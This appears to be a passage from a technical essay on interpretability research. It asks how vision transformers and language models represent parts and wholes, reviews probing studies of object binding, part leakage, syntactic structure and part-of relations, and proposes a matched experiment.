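Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of small square patches and keep an activation vector for each, much as a language model keeps one for each token. A single patch vector is no more spatial than a token vector. The image's layout is in the arrangement of the patches, and the network can use it only because its designers add position information to the vectors.

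*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled about 6,600 features of vision transformers by hand. Some features in early layers each responded to a particular row, column or patch of the image grid, and together they covered the whole grid. Later layers had features for parts of objects, including one that was active on the foreheads of various animals. That feature shows where a forehead is, but not which animal it belongs to.

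To record that, the network would have to link the forehead's patches to the rest of the animal. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) looked for such links with a probe that takes two patch vectors and predicts whether the patches belong to the same object. The probe predicted this reliably, especially for DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. The paper doesn't establish that the network's performance on other tasks depends on this information.

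Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the links also weaken with distance. For large objects in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probe gave two patches of the same object a 0.74 probability of belonging together when they were neighbours and 0.50 when they were more than 22 steps apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. If two dogs stand side by side, it may therefore assign one dog's leg to the other.

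Singal then tested pairs in which one patch lay on a part, such as a handle, and the other on the whole, such as a mug. The probe grouped these as often as it grouped two patches of the whole. This is evidence that the network treats the handle as belonging to the mug, but not that it represents the handle as a part. The probe couldn't have shown that, because it can't distinguish which patch is the part and which is the whole. Its score for patches x and y is x · Wy + b with a symmetric matrix W, so swapping the patches never changes the result.

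### Leakage between parts

If image models got their parts from the layout of the image, the vectors over a bird's wing would mainly describe the wing. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues tested this in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), using photographs of birds and faces that people had labelled with attributes of particular parts, such as a black bill. They divided each bird or face into regions with an existing method, then trained a linear classifier on each region's vector to predict all the attributes.

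Their measure, part specificity, compares the right region with the wrong ones. For a part g, such as the head, it is

PS(g) = average score from the regions that match g − average score from the other regions.

The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it. If the head region predicts head attributes with a score of 0.60 and the other regions average 0.58, the part specificity for heads is 0.02. The overall figure is the average over all parts.

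A low figure could mean that information about the head has leaked into the wing's vector. It could also mean that birds with black heads tend to have black wings, so even a vector that described only the wing would predict the head's colour. To separate these explanations, Aniraj and colleagues computed the vectors in two ways. In late masking, the network processes the whole image before they average the patch vectors in each region. In early masking, they block attention between regions in every layer, so each region's vector depends only on its own pixels.

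| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

With late masking, the wrong region predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one in every model. The face results are stronger evidence of leakage than the bird results, because blocking attention raised part specificity by more than 0.22 for faces. For birds, part specificity stayed at 0.07 or below even when leakage was impossible, so much of what can be predicted about a head from a wing comes from real correlations between their colours.

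Leakage also affects how a network learns to find parts. Aniraj and colleagues trained a model to discover parts by predicting attributes. With late masking, the model could predict attributes successfully from regions that covered only a fragment of the relevant part, because the fragment's vector contained information about the rest. Adding a second stage with early masking made the regions expand. On faces, agreement between the discovered regions and labelled landmarks rose from 49 to 98, where 100 is perfect agreement.

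The network records overlapping information at the wing and the head, even though the two regions don't overlap, so a researcher can't identify the representation of a part simply by taking the vectors at the part's location. This isn't necessarily a fault. A vector over the wing may describe the whole bird because the network has to represent what the wing belongs to, and GLOM was meant to store the vector for a whole at every location that the whole covers.

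### Encoding each part alone

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much image classifiers depend on leakage. The classifiers they studied justify each decision by pointing to regions, for example by reporting that a bird's beak resembles a typical beak of some species. They encoded each region with no other patches present and checked whether the classifiers could still identify 200 species of bird. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

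| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The middle column exaggerates the problem because the networks had never been given isolated regions before. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so its regions evidently contain nearly enough information on their own. ProtoViT's accuracy collapsed partly because of its choice of regions, and rose to 44.8 per cent when Tomczyk and colleagues substituted their own. But ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer remained 29 and 41 points below their normal accuracy.

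In a more direct test, the researchers replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise, and left the rest of the image alone. The part-based classifiers still assigned the missing part 62 to 108 per cent of its original evidence. A classifier's output may therefore indicate that it recognised a bird by its beak when most of the evidence came from elsewhere in the picture.

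Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that encodes each of six parts alone and then each pair of parts together. Its score for a species is the sum of the terms for the parts and pairs. The classifier identified 91.9 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for the same model with unrestricted attention. When the researchers replaced a part with the same part from another species, that part's term favoured the new species in 57 to 80 per cent of cases on their fine-grained datasets, and the original species in at most 0.5 per cent. The terms for the other parts barely changed.

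IsoPartFormer shifts every part to the centre of the grid before encoding it, even when it encodes pairs, so the terms contain almost no information about the parts' relative positions. The model needs the layout of the image to find the parts, but it can then identify the species without information about how the parts fit together. So in vision, layout alone doesn't guarantee separate representations of parts, and a network that has such representations may make little use of layout.

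### The layout of a sentence

Text has a layout, like an image, but in one dimension. Letters are parts of words, words of phrases, and phrases of sentences. In "the old dog chased the cat", the phrase "the cat" lies inside "chased the cat", just as a wheel's region lies inside a car's. A transformer keeps the vectors for these words in order, so a phrase corresponds to a series of consecutive vectors, just as an object corresponds to a group of patches.

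The words "dog chased" can appear together in a sentence without forming a phrase, just as half a car door is a region of an image but not a component of the car. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) tested whether people and ChatGPT treat phrases as units. Both received one demonstration, in which a phrase was deleted from a sentence, and were asked to make a similar deletion in a new sentence. Both removed complete grammatical units more often than expected by chance, although the demonstration didn't mention grammar.

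Some literal parts of a text, such as letters, may be missing from a language model's input. The model can receive "short" as a single token with no letters inside it, so it has to learn that "short" begins with S as a fact about the token, much as an image model has to learn that cars have engines. The first-letter experiments on feature absorption therefore studied learned knowledge about a part, even though a human reader can see the letter.

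### Reading phrase structure from activations

The best-known method for finding sentence structure in activations dates from 2019, when Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe. It relies on a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" both depend on "chased", and each "the" depends on the noun after it. The distance between two words is the number of links between them. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, give the probe's formula as

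d(u, v) = ‖B(hᵤ − hᵥ)‖²,

where hᵤ and hᵥ are the activation vectors for the two words and B is a matrix that researchers train to make d match the distance in the tree.

Squared distances can match the tree exactly if every link has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Suppose B maps "chased" to (0, 0, 0), "dog" to (1, 0, 0), "cat" to (0, 1, 0) and the first "the" to (1, 0, 1). The squared distance from "the" is 1 to "dog", 2 to "chased" and 3 to "cat", the same as the number of links between "the" and each word in the tree.

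A dependency tree shows only indirectly what is part of what. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" depends on "chased" but isn't part of it. A phrase consists of a word and everything below it in the tree, so "dog" and its "the" form "the dog". Finding phrases therefore requires knowing which end of each link is higher, and the distances between words in the tree don't show that. If "dog" were at the top instead of "chased", all the distances would be the same, but "chased the cat" would be a phrase and "the dog" wouldn't.

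*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that structural probes represent deeply nested structures poorly and are more likely to link words that are close together, which resembles the effect of distance on the image probe. The structural probes still identified grammatical links far more accurately than a simple linear baseline or the raw activations did.

Chen and Chin looked for structure that the training trees don't contain. They used sets of three questions, such as:

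- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, the pronoun after the first verb is one link from the final verb. If activations recorded only the tree, the probe should give the same distance every time. Compared with the first question, the distance was longer in the second and shorter in the third. This held at most layers in all 13 language models tested, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

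The word "to" separates the pronoun from the verb in the second question, so the bias towards neighbouring words could explain why that distance is longer. The bias can't explain the third result, because "he ate" and "him eat" are both adjacent pairs. Chen and Chin explain that result with phase theory, which holds that grammar builds a sentence in stages and closes off each completed clause as a unit. The shorter distance would then mean that "he" and "ate" belong to the same closed unit.

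A simpler possible explanation is that "he" is the usual form for a subject and "him" isn't. To rule out such explanations, Chen and Chin kept the words the same and replaced the model's internal activation for the first verb with its activation for a verb from another condition. In 8 of the 13 models, this shifted the pronoun's distance from the final verb and its distance from "what" in opposite directions, as phase theory predicts.

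The effects were modest, at about 5 to 20 per cent of the distance in the first question. Phase theory also says that two opposing influences act in the third question, so a change in either direction might have fit the theory. The experiment is therefore better evidence that activations reflect how clauses are built than that phase theory describes the units correctly. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' answers depend on this structure.

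### Parts of the text and parts of the world

Even if a language model knew perfectly which phrases are parts of other phrases, that wouldn't show that it represents wheels as parts of cars. The relation between two phrases can be the reverse of the relation between the objects they describe. In "the wheel of the car", the phrase for the car is part of the phrase for the wheel, even though the wheel is part of the car.

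In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model also represents the structure of what a text describes. They used short descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Other descriptions concerned family trees, metro maps, the order of numerical variables and people who follow or help one another. They mention part–whole connections in their introduction but didn't test them.

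Their polar probe extends the structural probe. It maps each object's vector into a new space, where the distance between two objects should reflect how many relations separate them and the direction should reflect the type of relation. For example, "left of" might always correspond to one direction and "below" to another. So that the probe could not rely on word order, the researchers described the relations in random order, then listed all the objects again at the end in a fixed order and used the vectors from that list.

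In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, distances in the new space had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances. For types of relation, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.7. Both correlations fell as the descriptions included more objects, and both were close to zero in an untrained network. Changing the activations along the probe's directions also changed the model's answers to questions about the scenes.

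These results are good evidence that a language model can represent the spatial layout of objects. Given text about a ball to the left of a plane, a model can arrange its representations of the two objects in activation space, although neither object occupies a region of the input.

Part-of would be harder to represent this way than "left of", because a whole usually has several parts. Suppose every part differs from its whole by the same vector p. If the house is at (0, 0) and p is (1, 0), the roof and the wall are both at (1, 0), so the code can't distinguish them. The same problem arises in family trees when a parent has two children, and the probe still worked reasonably well on those. A network could keep the parts separate by adding a different vector to p for each part, but then the direction of p would identify the relation only approximately.

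Part-of chains would work better. If a handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, the handle differs from the house by 2p. The direction still indicates parthood, and the greater distance shows that the handle isn't an immediate part.

### Looking for a part-of direction

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested relations that a text states about particular objects. A model could also store the general knowledge that cars have wheels, and Proietti and Lenci's search for a parthood direction concerned knowledge of this kind. They used 1,742 pairs of words, such as "wheel" and "car", and the word vectors at the input and output ends of Llama 2 7B. They subtracted the vector for the whole from the vector for the part in each pair and averaged the results:

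direction = (1/n) × Σ(part − whole).

They then took the dot product of this direction with the difference for each pair, leaving that pair out of the average. If one direction represented parthood, almost every real pair should have a clearly positive dot product, and random pairs should be close to zero. The random pairs were close to zero, but only 69 to 73 per cent of the real pairs had a positive dot product, depending on the model version and which end they tested. Only 10 to 14 per cent of the real pairs scored higher than the highest random pair, though that threshold is demanding because one unusual random pair can set it.

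Proietti and Lenci got much clearer results when they estimated a separate direction for each class of object. The table gives the average dot product of each class's pairs with each direction.

| Pairs tested | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
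| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Proietti and Lenci suspect that the similarity between the wholes explains much of this pattern. To see how this could happen, suppose all bird names have roughly the same vector b, and we pair them with unrelated words whose vectors average to zero. The average difference is then −b. A new pair of an unrelated word r and a bird has the difference r − b, and its dot product with −b is ‖b‖² − r · b, which is usually positive. The "bird part" direction would therefore fit pairs that have nothing to do with parts. This could also explain why birds and mammals align slightly with each other's directions, since both are animals. A useful control would keep the bird names and replace their parts with unrelated words.

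Proietti and Lenci tested whether language models accept true statements about parts and reject the reversed ones. GPT-4 was the strongest model they tested, but it passed for at most 69 per cent of the pairs from ConceptNet. Tests of current models would be more informative, but newer research often leaves out parthood. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) covers synonyms, antonyms and both directions of the kind-of relation in Llama 3.1 8B, but not the part-of relation.

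Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, did include it. They used words from ordinary sentences, each labeled with its sense, and no word in the test pairs had appeared in training. For each relation r, their probe learns a matrix Wᵣ and scores the word vectors w and v by w · Wᵣv, without assuming that one direction fits every pair. Since Wᵣ needn't be symmetric, the order of the words can matter. If Wᵣ has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the pair (1, 0), (0, 1) scores 1, but the reversed pair scores 0.

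The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well the probe identified each relation. They also measured how often it labelled a pair correctly in both orders, for example "leg, body" as part and whole and "body, leg" as whole and part. Each result is the probe's score minus the score of a probe trained on random vectors. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with fastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

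| Order of the pair | Relation identified, Llama | Relation identified, fastText | Right in both orders, Llama | Right in both orders, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, general | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| General, specific | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Part, whole | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Whole, part | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The probe identified part-of about as well as kind-of, which suggests that the two relations are similarly easy to read from Llama's vectors. But it was much less likely to get both orders of a pair right for part-of than for kind-of. It may have confused the part with the whole, or it may have missed the relation entirely in one of the orders. The probe also had fewer examples of part-of to learn from, with about 350 pairs of word senses for each direction, compared with about 3,570 for kind-of.

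All of these scores are low, and the researchers took the vectors for their main results from the last layer, where the model prepares to predict the next word. The test is still better than a search for a single direction, and its result is more favourable to part-of. Llama's vectors contain some general information about which things are parts of which, although the information about the direction of the relation is weak. Cao, Yamada and colleagues tested whether the probe extended to longer chains for kind-of but not for part-of, because they hold that part-of isn't transitive. Defenders of classical mereology would disagree, and chains of components such as feather, wing and bird would be a good test.

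### Which relations need space

The argument from layout affects the four relations behind the word "part" differently. Inclusion of cases doesn't depend on spatial layout, because it compares sets of inputs, which can be photographs or sentences. The same problems arise in both kinds of model. Grandien and colleagues found feature absorption in SAEs trained on image models, including a "soft" form in which the parent feature stays on but weakens as its child becomes more active. For example, an image of a tennis racket might activate the racket feature strongly and the tennis feature only weakly.

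Claims about vector components and shared neurons don't depend on spatial layout either, because any network has activation vectors that one can try to write as sums and neurons that several features may share. These claims can be tested in both image and language models, but a positive result in one is not evidence about the other. For example, the geometry of kinds in language models may come from how often words occur together, and images have different statistics. The car neuron in InceptionV1 has weights that detect wheels at the bottom of a region, and language models have no direct equivalent of the bottom.

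The relation of a constituent to a role is the only one of the four that may depend on space. It requires a record of which part belongs to which whole, and position in the image can provide it. GLOM's islands and the slot models' masks depend on position, so claims about them don't carry over to language models. Capsules depend on pose, which is also spatial. But grammar can provide the same kind of record for a sentence, and tensor products need neither space nor word order once the network has assigned the roles.

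### A fair comparison

Existing tests on image models concern a particular wing on a particular bird, while the searches for a part-of direction in language models concern general facts about wings and birds. If the results differ, the cause may be this difference in what was tested rather than a difference between the models.

A fair experiment would show both models the same particular objects. It could work like this:

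1. Invent a type of object, such as a "blick", which is a rod with a "dax" at one end and two "wugs" along its length. Neither model can then rely on what it has learned about real objects.
2. Put two blicks in each scene and choose the colour of every piece independently, so that the colour of one piece reveals nothing about another.
3. Draw each scene, and also describe it in several texts with the sentences in different orders. The texts should say how the pieces are joined but avoid "part of", because the drawing doesn't contain those words.
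4. Obtain a vector for each piece and each blick. In the drawing, this can be the average over its patches. When testing a piece against its own blick, leave that piece's patches out of the blick's average, or the whole will contain the part by construction. In the text, list the pieces and blicks again at the end and use the vectors from the list.
5. Train the same type of probe on the same number of scenes for both models, with a matrix that allows order to matter. Then test it on invented objects of other types.

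The probe should distinguish a dax's own blick from the other blick in the scene, the part from the whole, and joined pieces from pieces that only lie next to each other. The last comparison matters most for the image model because the same-object signal weakens with distance. The researchers should also vary the distance between the pieces in the drawing and between their mentions in the text, and repeat the test on untrained networks.

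A model that accepts both images and text would allow a stricter test, because researchers could train the probe on drawings and apply it to descriptions. If the probe still worked, the model would probably be representing part-of the same way in both. If separate probes worked but neither transferred, the model would be representing the relation differently in each. Researchers could then change the activations so that the probe assigns the dax to the other blick, and ask the model what colour the dax's rod is. If the answer changed accordingly for both drawings and texts, the model would be using the relation in both.
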